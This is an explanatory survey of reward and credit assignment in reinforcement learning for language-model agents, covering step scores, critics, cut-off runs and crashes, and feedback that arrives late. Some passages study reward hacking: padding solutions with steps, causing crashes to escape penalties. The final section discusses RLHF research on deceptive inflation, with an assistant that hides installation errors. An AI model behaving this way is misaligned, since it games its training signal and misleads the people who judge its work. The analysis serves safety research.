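*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that resampling also strengthens penalties more than rewards on hard tasks. If each rollout has a 5 per cent chance of success, a failed rollout has about a 30 per cent chance of sharing its group of eight with a success. Dropping the groups without a success therefore makes the average penalty per failure about 3.3 times as large, while the average advantage of a success hardly changes. Total penalties still don't outweigh total rewards, because the advantages in every group that DAPO keeps add up to zero.

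The experimental evidence on resampling is mixed. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), resampling held back improvement after about 75 training steps. The paper attributes this to filtering, which it says can remove a task's correct answers and leave the inferior ones, but this doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which drops whole groups. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), recommends starting with plain GRPO and adding resampling if equal-score groups become more common on a task that can't be made easier.

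### Giving different steps different credit

Mixed groups solve only part of the problem, because every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage. Zhang describes many methods that give different steps different credit, but declines to rank them because the papers use different models, data and computing budgets. Each gain below therefore comes from a comparison within one paper.

#### Step scores from a reward model

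A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. Math-Shepherd creates the training data for one without human markers:

1. Cut a written solution after each step.
2. From each cut, have a model finish the solution several times.
3. Label the step as correct if enough of the endings reach the known answer.
4. Train the network to predict these labels.

Adding up the step scores lets the model raise its total by padding the solution with harmless steps. If each one earns 0.8, ten restatements of the problem add 8. PURE, another method in the survey, instead sets the value of a point in the solution to the lowest score of any later step. If one of those steps scores 0.1, the value is at most 0.1, however much padding the model adds.

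SPRO removes a step from the solution and measures how much the probability of a correct answer falls, without using a separate reward model. Zhang reports that SPRO trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO.

#### Value networks

A value network, or critic, can assign credit to an action based on how the action changes the predicted return. AgentPRM trains its critic with temporal-difference learning, so it doesn't need to finish the task many times from every step. According to Zhang, this was eight times as sample-efficient as training on labels from those repeated runs.

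Two papers from October 2026 try to make critics more reliable on long tasks. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, first tested how well an ordinary critic ranks actions. They stopped agents partway through simulated household and shopping tasks, sampled several next actions, and continued from each one several times to estimate its value. The critic's ranking agreed less with these estimates for actions further from the end of the run, and agreement was close to chance for the furthest ones.

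The SCALE method adds a second output to the critic that predicts the probability that the task will succeed. As in RUDDER, each action's immediate credit is the change in the prediction, with the actual outcome as the last value. Suppose the predictions before four actions are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and the task succeeds, which counts as 1. The changes are +0.2, −0.3, +0.2 and +0.4. SCALE also credits each action with the later changes, each multiplied by λ once for every step of delay. With λ = 0.5, the total credits are 0.15, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

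SCALE adds this credit to the ordinary advantage, weighted by how reliable the success predictions have been. The weight is the product of two measures of how much better the predictions are than a baseline that always predicts the average success rate. If both measures are 0.4, the weight is 0.16. If the predictions are no better than that baseline, the weight is 0 and the method falls back on the ordinary critic.

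With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded on 97.4 per cent of the household tasks and 83.8 per cent of the shopping tasks, averaged over three runs. GRPO achieved 77.6 and 66.1 per cent, and the best rival methods achieved 94.5 and 79.7 per cent. Predicting success accounts for only part of SCALE's gain over PPO, the standard critic-based method. On a test of calling software functions, PPO scored 36.25, SCALE without the success output scored 43.25, and full SCALE scored 51.75.

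In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,048 runs of a search agent and found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation in a critic's estimates within a run. They therefore pass credit back from turn to turn. Credit that fades by 1 per cent per token would shrink to about 0.00004 of its original strength over 1,000 tokens, but credit that fades by 20 per cent per turn still has a third of its strength after five turns.

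The method then adjusts each token's credit by the difference between its local estimate and the average estimate for the turn, which leaves the turn's average credit unchanged. If a turn's credit is 0.5 and the local estimates for its three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average estimate is 0.3 and the tokens get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method answered 48.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 39.3 for GRPO and 43.8 for the best competing method. Without the adjustment within turns, it scored 41.8. Each setting had only one training run.

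#### Re-running from an intermediate point

VinePPO replaces the critic's value estimates with averages from new attempts. To estimate the value of a point in a solution, it has the model finish from there several times and averages the scores. If two of eight attempts succeed from just before a step and six of eight succeed from just after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75.

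Zhang reports that VinePPO improved on PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, but generating new endings from every step takes a lot of computation. A 20,000-token solution with 20 steps and eight endings per step would need about 1.6 million extra tokens. For agents, the environment also has to return to its earlier state, which may be impossible if the agent has sent an email or a web page has changed.

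GiGPO avoids re-running by comparing what followed when rollouts in a group happened to pass through the same state, so it helps only where states recur. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it succeeded on 90.8 per cent of the household tasks, 13 percentage points more than GRPO.

#### Judgement in hindsight

HCAPO estimates the hindsight probabilities described earlier by running the language model again with the outcome added to its input, as *GraphHCA* (2026) describes, so it doesn't need to train a separate classifier. If the model originally gave an action a probability of 0.2, and gives it 0.5 when the task's success is included in the input, the ratio is 2.5 and the action gets more credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which introduced HCAPO, acknowledges that small models may judge less precisely and that adding the outcome makes the input unlike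 what the model normally receives.

Other methods use a model to judge each turn directly. Zhang reports that one of them, TARL, raised the pass rate on a test of tool-using agents by more than 6 per cent over strong baselines, although the method also changed the mix of training tasks.

A model can't always assign credit correctly from the record of a run alone. Suppose a hidden condition holds half the time, the agent happens to choose action A exactly when it holds and action B when it doesn't, and every run succeeds. It may be that A always works and B works only without the condition, or that B always works and A works only with it. The record is the same in both cases, but A is the better choice on average in the first and B is better in the second. Zhang uses an example like this to argue that hindsight scores are only estimates until someone checks them by re-running the task.

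### When the final score is misleading

Even with a perfect checker, the final score may not reflect how good the reasoning was. GRPO reinforces every token of an inconclusive argument if the model then guesses the right answer, and discourages every token of a good argument if the model makes a mistake at the end.

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured how often this happens. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from two models with 30 billion parameters, kept the first 90 per cent of the reasoning in each, and had the models write new endings. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, only 74 per cent of the new endings were correct on average. Many incorrect solutions also led to correct new endings. Among both correct and incorrect solutions, the new results differed more from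 the original ones when the original solution was shorter.

If a model rewrites the last tenth of a correct run and gets a wrong answer, the first nine tenths did not reliably lead to the right one. The original answer wasn't necessarily a guess, since the decisive step may have come in the last tenth or the new ending may have contained a new mistake. The finding raises a concern about training schemes that give extra reward for short correct answers, because those answers are the most likely to be right by luck.

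Qian and colleagues turned the measurement into a training method:

1. Generate 16 rollouts for each task.
2. Cut each one at 90 per cent of its reasoning and sample eight new endings.
3. Replace its score with the average score of those endings.
4. Compute advantages within the group as usual.
5. If a rollout has a positive advantage but a wrong answer, replace it with a version that has one of the correct endings.

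Suppose a group contains two rollouts, each with eight new endings. The first rollout is correct, but only two of its new endings are. The second is wrong, but six of its new endings are correct. Ordinary GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, before dividing by the standard deviation. With the new scores of 0.25 and 0.75, the advantages are −0.25 and +0.25, so training now discourages the correct rollout, which was a lucky guess. The new scores can also differ within a group whose rollouts all failed.

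The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME, a mathematics competition, after training on mathematics problems. The larger groups had 128 rollouts each, the same as the total number of new endings per task in the double-rollout method.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with larger groups | Double rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, AIME 2025 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
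| Nemotron, AIME 2026 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen, AIME 2026 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

The larger groups used eight times as much computation per step as plain GRPO and hardly helped, so the gain doesn't come just from more sampling. The double-rollout method used about twice as much computation for rollouts as GRPO, but reached its best results in 16 to 30 training steps, compared with 30 to 45 for GRPO. The gains are modest, since an AIME year has only 30 problems and 3.9 points is little more than one of them. Qian and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on these same tests. On coding problems, the double-rollout method came first on only one of the two test sets for each model.

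Where the reasoning is cut matters. Keeping a quarter of it or less made the model worse than before training, because the endings then mostly measured how hard the problem was. Keeping 99 per cent lost most of the gain on AIME 2026, because the kept text often already contained the answer.

### Errors and exploits in step scores

Qian and colleagues re-run solutions partly because they distrust process reward models. They argue that these add new errors and give the language model more opportunities to exploit the reward. Jang says laboratories usually score the whole answer because rewards for individual tokens are often misspecified.

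How easily a model can exploit a wrong step score depends on how training uses the score. In SCALE, the changes in predicted success over a run add up to the final outcome minus the first prediction, much as in potential-based shaping. If an action wrongly raises the critic's prediction, the prediction has to fall again by the end of a failed run. This only partly protects against exploitation, because when λ is below 1, only part of that later fall counts against the action.

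Adding a score for each step to the final score can rank a failed run above a successful one. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. Each assessment counts as +0.1, 0 or −0.1, and the total is added to the final score. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the assessments are added at full weight, a failed run with 20 favourable assessments would score 2, while a successful run with five would score 1.5.

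To limit this risk, Wang and colleagues give the assessments no weight for the first 40 training steps, raise the weight to 1 by step 50, and reduce it to 0 between steps 70 and 80. The delay gives the model time to learn to assess itself, and the final reduction lets training end on the real reward. With a model of 4 billion parameters, success on the household tasks rose from 86.7 per cent with GRPO to 91.4 per cent when the assessments only guided the next action, and to 96.9 per cent when they also counted as reward. On the shopping tasks, the figures were 71.9, 77.3 and 78.1 per cent, so most of the gain there came from writing the assessments rather than from counting them as reward.

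Step scores can also do harm even when the model doesn't exploit them. On the function-calling test, SCALE scored 46.25 without its success-based credit, but only 39.75 when that credit used just the immediate change in the prediction. The full method scored 51.75, or 48.00 without the reliability weighting. It seems that step scores can help a good deal when they are accurate and training limits their influence, but poor ones can be worse than none. It is hard to tell how much of the reported benefit would hold up in a repeat, because only ten of the 42 papers that Zhang checked in full reported results from repeated training runs.

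## What happens in training when a run ends without a valid score?

The methods in the previous section assume that every run gets a score. In practice, some runs end without one, or with a number that doesn't measure the model's work. There are several causes:

- The run reaches a limit on time, text or turns before the model has finished.
- The environment crashes, for example because a server fails to start.
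- The grader fails. It may crash, run out of memory or return something that isn't a score.
- The training system discards an unfinished run, often because it is about to load a new version of the model.
- The score depends on a user who never responds.

When a run ends without a valid score, the training system needs a rule for what to record. If the run crashed, its reward is unobserved, because the attempt might have succeeded. If a limit stopped the run, its outcome is censored, meaning the run was cut off before the outcome could be seen, unless the limit is part of the task.

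### Is a time limit a real ending?

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks that a designer interrupts only for training. Interrupting and restarting a task often gives the learner more varied experience. But many programs treat the interruption as the end of the task, so they set the value of everything after it to zero.

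Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and could stay upright forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, being upright is worth 100. The designer restarts the robot every 200 steps. If a one-step temporal-difference learner doesn't receive the time as an input and treats each restart as a real ending, it counts zero future reward after one upright step in 200. Its estimate settles at about 67, the solution to V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.995 × V.

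The remedy is to use the value estimate for the last state in place of the missing remainder. The learner's target is then

- r, if the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell
- r + γV(s′), on every other step, including one where time runs out

With this rule, the estimate settles at 100. For a whole interrupted run, the rule gives the n-step return described earlier, with n set by the time limit. Pardo and colleagues call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. They used it to train a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

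If the time limit is part of the task, it is correct to count the value after it as zero, but the learner needs to know how much time is left. In one example, the learner can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which the learner can't do without knowing which step that is. The hopping robot's equivalent was to throw itself forward just before time ran out. That works in a race, but it is a bad policy if the robot has to keep going.

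The mistake can also get worse as the learner improves. On some control tasks, a standard learner without a clock at first did as well as a learner with one, then levelled off. As it fell over less often, it reached the time limit more often, and similar situations began to produce inconsistent returns.

Group methods such as GRPO can't use this remedy directly, because they have no value network to estimate the reward a run would have received after the limit. They must score the interrupted run, leave it out, or find another way to measure what it had achieved.

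### Two crashes in a group of eight

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three succeed, three fail and two crash because of a server fault. The table shows the leave-one-out advantages under three rules.

| Rule for the crashed runs | Each success | Each failure | Each crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | 0.71 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Exclude them | 0.60 | −0.60 | No update | 0 |
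| Count them as 0 in the average, but don't train on their text | 0.71 | −0.43 | No update | 0.86 |

If the crashes count as zero, each success is compared with an average of 2/7 and each failure or crash with an average of 3/7. Training discourages everything the model wrote before the server failed, however good it was. It also rewards the successes too much and penalises the real failures too little. Excluding the crashes leaves six runs, so the average is 2/5 for each success and 3/5 for each failure. The rule in the last row does not discourage the text of the crashed runs, but it still uses the distorted averages.

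Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, exclude runs that end without a valid score. They trained models with 27 billion parameters on office tasks, code repair, terminal work and adding features to software. If the environment fails to start or a service breaks down, they leave the run out of both the average and the update. They also drop any group with fewer than two valid runs, since there is nothing left to compare.

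This rule works only if the model didn't cause the crash. If the model's program uses up the memory and crashes the environment, excluding the run hides a real mistake. In the example, an ordinary failure has an advantage of −0.6 and a crash has no effect, so a model that can cause crashes does better by crashing than by failing. A safe rule therefore needs a record of why each environment stopped.

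Graders can also fail without crashing. The reward on Zhang and colleagues' office tasks repeatedly collapsed during the first stage of training. They attribute this partly to a language model that graded the work too leniently when the agent made invalid tool calls. They tightened the checks, shortened the runs, and ended any run with a malformed call and scored it zero. Training was then stable from step 170 to step 270. Because they made these changes together, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

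A faulty grader may instead give every run a zero, which is also what happens when a task is too hard. When all rewards are zero, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends first checking how much rewards vary within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and the reward for correct formatting.

### Runs that use up their budget

A run that exceeds its budget is harder to classify than a server crash, because the model's own choices helped make it long. The model may have been working steadily on a difficult problem or repeating the same useless command.

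Maco-RL scores runs that exceed their budget differently depending on the task. Office tasks seldom need long runs, so Zhang and colleagues treat an overrun as a likely sign of repeated or invalid tool calls and score it at 0. The run still counts in both the average and the update. For the coding and terminal tasks, the checker tests the work as it stands when the budget runs out, and the run receives 80 per cent of the resulting score.

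Suppose two of eight repair attempts finish successfully, a third runs out of time with a working repair in place, and five fail. If the third scored 0, its advantage would be −0.29. With a score of 0.8, its advantage is 0.51, compared with 0.74 for each of the two that finished successfully. Testing unfinished work measures its value instead of assuming it, but this works only when the task leaves something to test. Half a mathematical proof may have no final answer to check. The paper's ablations compare ways of mixing and sampling tasks, so they don't show how much these rules contributed.

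#### Filtering and penalties in DAPO

*DAPO* describes two other treatments, both for mathematics. By default, its training system penalised any answer that exceeded the maximum length, even when the reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering leaves the text of these answers out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the model doesn't learn to avoid what it wrote. Adding this filtering to plain GRPO raised the score on the AIME 2024 problems from 30 to 36 per cent.

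Soft overlong punishment starts to penalise answers before they reach the length limit. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens carry no penalty. The penalty then grows steadily until it reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, the maximum. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through this range and loses 0.5, so a correct one scores 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty to a system that already used filtering and one other change raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 per cent. Each technique was added on top of the earlier ones, so the gains might differ in another order.

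The benefits of filtering and the soft penalty may not carry over to other tasks either. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle, and neither helped. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the length limit, while the soft penalty led to the shortest, which limited exploration and performance.

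#### A collapse caused by cut-off runs

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, describe how penalising long runs can go badly wrong. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific simulation software, with limits of 50 turns and about 65,000 tokens per run. A checker compiled the repaired program, ran the simulation and gave a score between 0 and 1. Runs that hit either limit generally scored 0.

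The table compares training that includes the text of those runs in the loss with training that leaves it out. Each row gives values from the first recorded step to the last.

| Measure | Text of cut-off runs included | Text of cut-off runs masked |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.339, rising to 0.573, then falling to 0.078 | 0.487 to 0.914 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 to 1,165 |
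| Turns per run | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |
| Share of runs cut off | 29% to 39% | 28.9% to 2.3% |

Without the mask, the model learned to write less in each turn. Shorter turns achieved less, so the model needed more of them and hit the 50-turn limit more often, which led to more penalties and made the problem worse. Averaging the loss with equal weight on every token added to the effect, because it gave the longest runs the most influence on the update.

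Geng and colleagues apply the rule in the last row of the crash table to overruns. A cut-off run still lowers the group average, but the model isn't trained on its text. They also switched off DAPO's length penalty. In one training run they checked, 119 of the 142 penalties had gone to runs that had already failed.

Keeping the zeros in the average still gives the model some incentive to finish. Suppose four of eight runs are cut off and score 0, while the other four finish and score 0.3. The average is 0.15, so each finished run gets an advantage of 0.15. If the cut-off runs were excluded, the average would be 0.3, every finished run would have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing. The rule can therefore reinforce mediocre work just because it was finished, but it doesn't penalize the individual steps of a long attempt.

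With the mask, the average reward on held-out repair tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for a plasma simulation and from 0.286 to 0.571 for an ocean model. These tests used only 14 and 21 tasks, and the instructions identified the line to repair. The comparison with the collapsed run is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the two runs started with different rewards and the study did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs. However, the fall in tokens per turn fits the proposed explanation well.

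This result may differ from the CountDown result because the runs were long for different reasons. Repairing a simulation can require many steps of reading and testing, so a penalty for length discourages necessary work. A number puzzle needs far fewer steps, and without a penalty the model may ramble. The same treatment therefore seems unlikely to suit both tasks.

### Long runs are not missing at random

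Geng and colleagues point out that the longest runs are often attempts at the hardest repairs, so leaving out the cut-off runs changes which problems the model learns from. Leaving them out would be harmless if the limit cut off runs at random.

Suppose a model can fix a bug with a quick patch or a thorough rewrite. The patch always finishes within the time limit and works 40 per cent of the time. Half of the rewrites hit the limit. Of the rewrites that finish, 80 per cent work. The others tend to involve harder bugs, and 50 per cent of them would have worked if they had finished. The true success rate of a rewrite is therefore 65 per cent.

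Counting the cut-off rewrites as failures gives a success rate of 40 per cent, which makes rewriting look no better than patching. Excluding them gives 80 per cent, which is too high. But if the same limit will apply when people use the model, 40 per cent is the right answer, because an unfinished rewrite is of no use to them.

Excluding runs without a valid score also shifts training towards easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, each task gets eight rollouts, and the limit stops 5 per cent of the easy runs and 60 per cent of the hard ones. An easy task then keeps 7.6 rollouts on average and a hard one keeps 3.2, so hard tasks make up half of the task list but only about 30 per cent of the usable data.

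The same selection can distort reports of progress. At the start of Geng and colleagues' training on the plasma simulation, 39.5 per cent of runs were cut off. The average reward was 0.427 over all runs but 0.683 over those that finished. By the end, only 6.6 per cent were cut off, and the two averages were 0.828 and 0.883. The average over finished runs rose about half as much as the average over all runs, because much of the improvement came from runs finishing more often.

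One way to reduce the bias would be to let a random tenth of the cut-off runs continue to the end and count each of those runs ten times. The estimate would be right on average for a model run without a limit, but it would be noisy, and the extra computation would go to the longest runs.

### When every run is cut off

If all the rollouts in a group reach the limit before giving an answer, they all score zero and there is nothing to compare. With eight independent rollouts, this happens in 0.4 per cent of groups if each rollout has a 50 per cent chance of being cut off, and in 43 per cent if that chance is 90 per cent. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, call the resulting loss of feedback "reward starvation".

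When every run in a group lacks a valid score, none of the earlier rules can recover a signal, and excluding the runs would leave the group empty. In Geng and colleagues' system, a batch of only cut-off runs produces no update. A system that resamples until it has enough mixed groups, as DAPO does, would keep sampling and never fill its batch if every group were like this.

A longer limit would help but require more computation. Yang and colleagues instead put three problems in one prompt, with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The score is the share of the three problems that the model answers correctly, and answers completed before the limit still count. In their example, four rollouts are all cut off, after zero, one, two and one correct answers. The average score is 1/3, so the advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, which gives a useful comparison within the group even though no rollout finished.

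The method works only if the training system keeps the cut-off runs, because overlong filtering would discard the text that earned the credit. It also fails if the limit is too short for even one answer, or if every run gets the same number of answers right.

The shared limit encourages short answers without a separate length penalty, because wasted words leave less room for the next problem. Over 1,000 training steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average share of correct answers rose from 14.2 to 50.9 per cent, and the combined answers became 27 per cent shorter. When tested on one problem at a time, the trained model averaged 69.7 per cent on nine mathematics tests, up from 68.8 per cent before training.

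Each training step used 79 per cent fewer tokens than a step of ordinary GRPO with a limit of 32,000. The study didn't compare the total tokens needed to reach the same accuracy, so the overall reduction may differ. Fewer than 10 per cent of the ordinary runs were cut off, so the comparison also doesn't measure how much starvation harms training. The argument that starvation occurs rests on simple arithmetic, while the experiments mainly show that training can work with a short limit.

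#### Raising the limit during training

Another approach is to start with a short time limit and raise it as the model improves. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They stopped every run at a time limit, which they raised in stages, and had another model grade whatever code the agent had written when the run stopped. The grader gave partial credit, so a run could earn a score long before the agent had reproduced the whole paper.

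This stage of training raised the agent's average score on PaperBench, a test of the same kind of task, from 55.92 to 62.59. The gain reflects reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't show that rising limits are better than a fixed one. An early limit may also favour work that raises the score quickly over preparation that would raise it hours later, because the judge's score doesn't include an estimate of what the agent would achieve in the rest of the run.

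Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Long-MDR*, using an agent that searches the web and examines images. When they allowed 75 tool-use turns from the start, the agent's early test results were about the same as with a limit of 25, and then got worse. Results improved in the main run, where they raised the limit to 75 in stages. They argue that a weak agent uses the extra turns to extend searches that have already gone wrong. The evidence comes from individual training runs, and the main run also included other measures to keep training stable.

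### Scores for an older version of the model

Even a run that finishes normally can produce a score too late. If the training system waited for the slowest run before each update, much of its hardware would sit idle. Many systems therefore generate new runs while they update the model, which is called asynchronous training. As a result, a run's score may arrive after the model that produced the run has been updated.

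A score from a run by an older version of the model is still correct for that run. But the older model chose its actions with different probabilities, so its runs are not a fair sample of what the current model would do. The value of an early choice also depends on the actions that follow it, and the current model might choose different ones.

Geng and colleagues train on runs that are one update old and use importance weights to correct for the change in the model. Each token's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the weight is 1.5. They cap the weight at 2, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as 2 instead of 5. Multiplying the ratios over a whole run would correct for the change more fully, but a 1 per cent difference on every token would compound to a factor of about 145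 after 500 tokens. The capped weights are more stable but leave some bias.

Zhang and colleagues limit the age of the data by labelling each group of runs with the version of the model that started it and dropping groups that are too old. In the second stage of training, they load new weights into the generating model after every two updates and discard any run still in progress. In many coding and terminal groups, they also stop the remaining runs after 40 minutes if at least 80 per cent of the group has finished.

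Discarding unfinished runs brings back the bias against long ones. Suppose the system loads new weights once an hour, interrupting any run in progress, and runs start at random times. A 10-minute run has a one in six chance of being interrupted, while a 45-minute run has a three in four chance. The discarded runs don't appear as failures or lower the average score, so this bias is easy to overlook.

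In training KLong, Liu and colleagues carried unfinished runs over to the next round, partly because a two-hour limit had caused most runs to end at the same time. This flooded the judge with requests while the machines that generate runs sat idle. Carrying runs over preserves long attempts, but different versions of the model may then have written different parts of the same run. Liu and colleagues also gave priority to requests from the tests used to measure progress, so that an overloaded judge would not make the test results misleading.

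Old data may be more harmful when a model trains on several kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues compared updates that mixed four kinds of task with updates that used one kind at a time. With one kind at a time, three updates on other tasks separated each update on office tasks from the next, and the office runs could date from before all three. The reward on office tasks fell to zero at step 25, and the model began to fail at using tools. With mixed updates, it stayed stable. The age of the data is a plausible explanation, but the experiment also changed the order of the tasks, so it can't separate the two effects.

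### Users who answer late or never

Scores from users can arrive late or not at all. A person who asks a chatbot for travel advice may not know whether it was good until after the trip, and most people may never report back. A missing score could mean that the advice worked, that it was useless or that the user forgot to respond.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 5 per cent of satisfied users and 20 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The system receives 40 good ratings and 40 bad ones. If it ignores silent users, it estimates that 50 per cent are satisfied. If it counts silence as failure, it estimates 4 per cent. The true figure is 80 per cent, but the system can't work that out from the ratings alone.

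Waiting longer would help only with users who eventually respond. For the others, the developer needs a separate measurement, such as a survey of a random sample with enough follow-up to reach people who would normally not respond.

User feedback is also hard to use with group comparisons. A training system can attempt the same coding task eight times, but a user normally sees only one answer to a question. With no other answers to compare, the system needs another baseline, such as a prediction of how satisfied that user would be. It also has to store the original conversation and the probability the model gave each token. If a rating arrives three weeks later, the model may have been updated several times, and the system needs those probabilities to calculate how far the current model has moved from the one the user rated.

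## How do irregular rewards affect what a system comes to value?

When a user never sends a rating, the training system has to use a substitute, such as the model's own prediction or the opinion of someone who saw only part of the work. A poor substitute makes value estimates less accurate and can train the model to pursue something its designers didn't want.

### A predictor that mostly trains on itself

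Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of how a brain could predict events minutes ahead when it finds out the truth only now and then. He calls it a toy model and hasn't simulated it.

At its centre is a short-term predictor. This is a learned function that takes in the context (what the animal perceives, thinks and plans) and outputs a number, which should match a supervisory signal that arrives about 0.3 seconds later. In Byrnes's main example, the number sets how fast the body makes digestive enzymes. Innate circuitry switches between two modes:

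- In override mode, the circuitry has good evidence and imposes its own answer. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry raises production. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, the circuitry stops it.
- In defer-to-predictor mode, the circuitry has no strong evidence, so the body follows the predictor's output. The predictor also gets its own output back as the supervisory signal.

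While the predictor trains on its own output, it learns nothing as long as the context stays the same, because its output doesn't change and there is no error. If the context changes, the new output becomes the target for the old one, as in temporal-difference learning. Overrides are the only source of outside information, so over time the predictor learns to output the average value of the next override, even if that override is a long way off. If nine in ten overrides specify a rate of 10 and the rest specify 0, the output settles at 9.

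Rare corrections can determine what the predictor outputs the rest of the time, because the same thought produces the same output at every moment. Someone on a ten-minute trip to a restaurant has the thought "I'm getting lunch" in mind the whole way. If the predictor's output for that thought is 2 and an override of 10 at the first bite moves it halfway to 10, the output is 6 throughout the next trip. In the ten-room chain, by contrast, one-step learning needed ten episodes to change the first room's value.

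Byrnes applies the same circuit to motivation. A person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no reward during the thirty seconds on the stairs. The predictor's positive output keeps them going until the sweater's warmth confirms the prediction.

A textbook learner treats each of those thirty seconds as a reward of 0 and estimates the sum of all later rewards. Byrnes's predictor treats them as providing no information and estimates only the next override. The two estimates agree when there is a single reward at the end, but if two rewards of 1 are on the way, the textbook value is 2 and Byrnes's is 1. His predictor also can't learn from an omitted reward unless something signals the omission, as the rule that stops production after a long wait does in the enzyme example.

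Without such a rule, a prediction could sustain itself indefinitely. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from David Burns, a writer on therapy. Burns was afraid of heights in high school, so a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. In Byrnes's account, nothing at the top of the ladder changed, so the fear predictor kept confirming its own output until the brainstem forced the body to calm down. The predictor then learned from the resulting error. The story fits the model well, but it is one person's recollection.

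One reader of the proposal objected that an output that rises and falls every 0.3 seconds would also match itself 0.3 seconds later. Byrnes agreed that such an output would produce no error, but replied that a function that learns slowly, and whose input context doesn't change, has no way to start oscillating.

Another reader objected that overrides depend on the predictions. If an animal makes too few enzymes, the next override will be a signal to make more, so a low output leads to a high override instead of predicting a low one. Byrnes answered that the output matches the average override only after learning has settled. In his example, overrides are either 0 or 10. At an output of 2, 90 per cent are 0, so the average override is 1 and the output falls. At an output of 1.7, 83 per cent are 0, so the average is also 1.7 and the output stays there. He conceded that "prediction" may be a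 misleading word here.

Byrnes also mentioned the extreme case in which every override copies the current output. The predictor would then keep whatever value it started with, and every check would appear to confirm that value. A human judge who always accepted a model's own account of its work would likewise correct nothing.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to score well on the reward model. If people see everything that happens in each run, and are more likely to choose a run the more its return exceeds the other's, then enough comparisons reveal every run's return, up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the learner sees everything but people see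 only part of it. This reverses the earlier problem, in which rewards were hidden from the learner.

An evaluator with partial information judges a run by what probably happened. RLHF therefore learns the evaluator's estimate

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

Here s is the true run, o(s) is the part the evaluator saw, B is the evaluator's belief about which run s′ took place, and G is the true return.

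One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages or print long logs. The numbers here are invented. The evaluator sees only the log, and thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a quiet success or a hidden failure. A long log does 1 unit of harm because it takes time to read, and hiding an error does 2 because the user discovers the failure later.

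| What happened | True return | Evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation worked, empty log | 10 | 4 |
| Installation worked, long log | 9 | 9 |
| Installation failed, error shown | 0 | 0 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −2 | 4 |

Training maximises the evaluator's estimate, shown in the last column, so the assistant learns to print long logs when the installation works and to hide the error when it fails. If half of all installations work, this behaviour has an average true return of 3.5 and an average estimate of 6.5. An assistant that stayed quiet after a success and showed its errors would average a true return of 5 but an estimate of only 2.

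Lang and colleagues define two faults, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the quiet, honest assistant:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the policy's runs by more on average, and the policy's estimated return is at least as high. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 3.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the policy's runs by less on average, but the policy's true return is lower. In the example, the average underestimate falls from 3 to 0.

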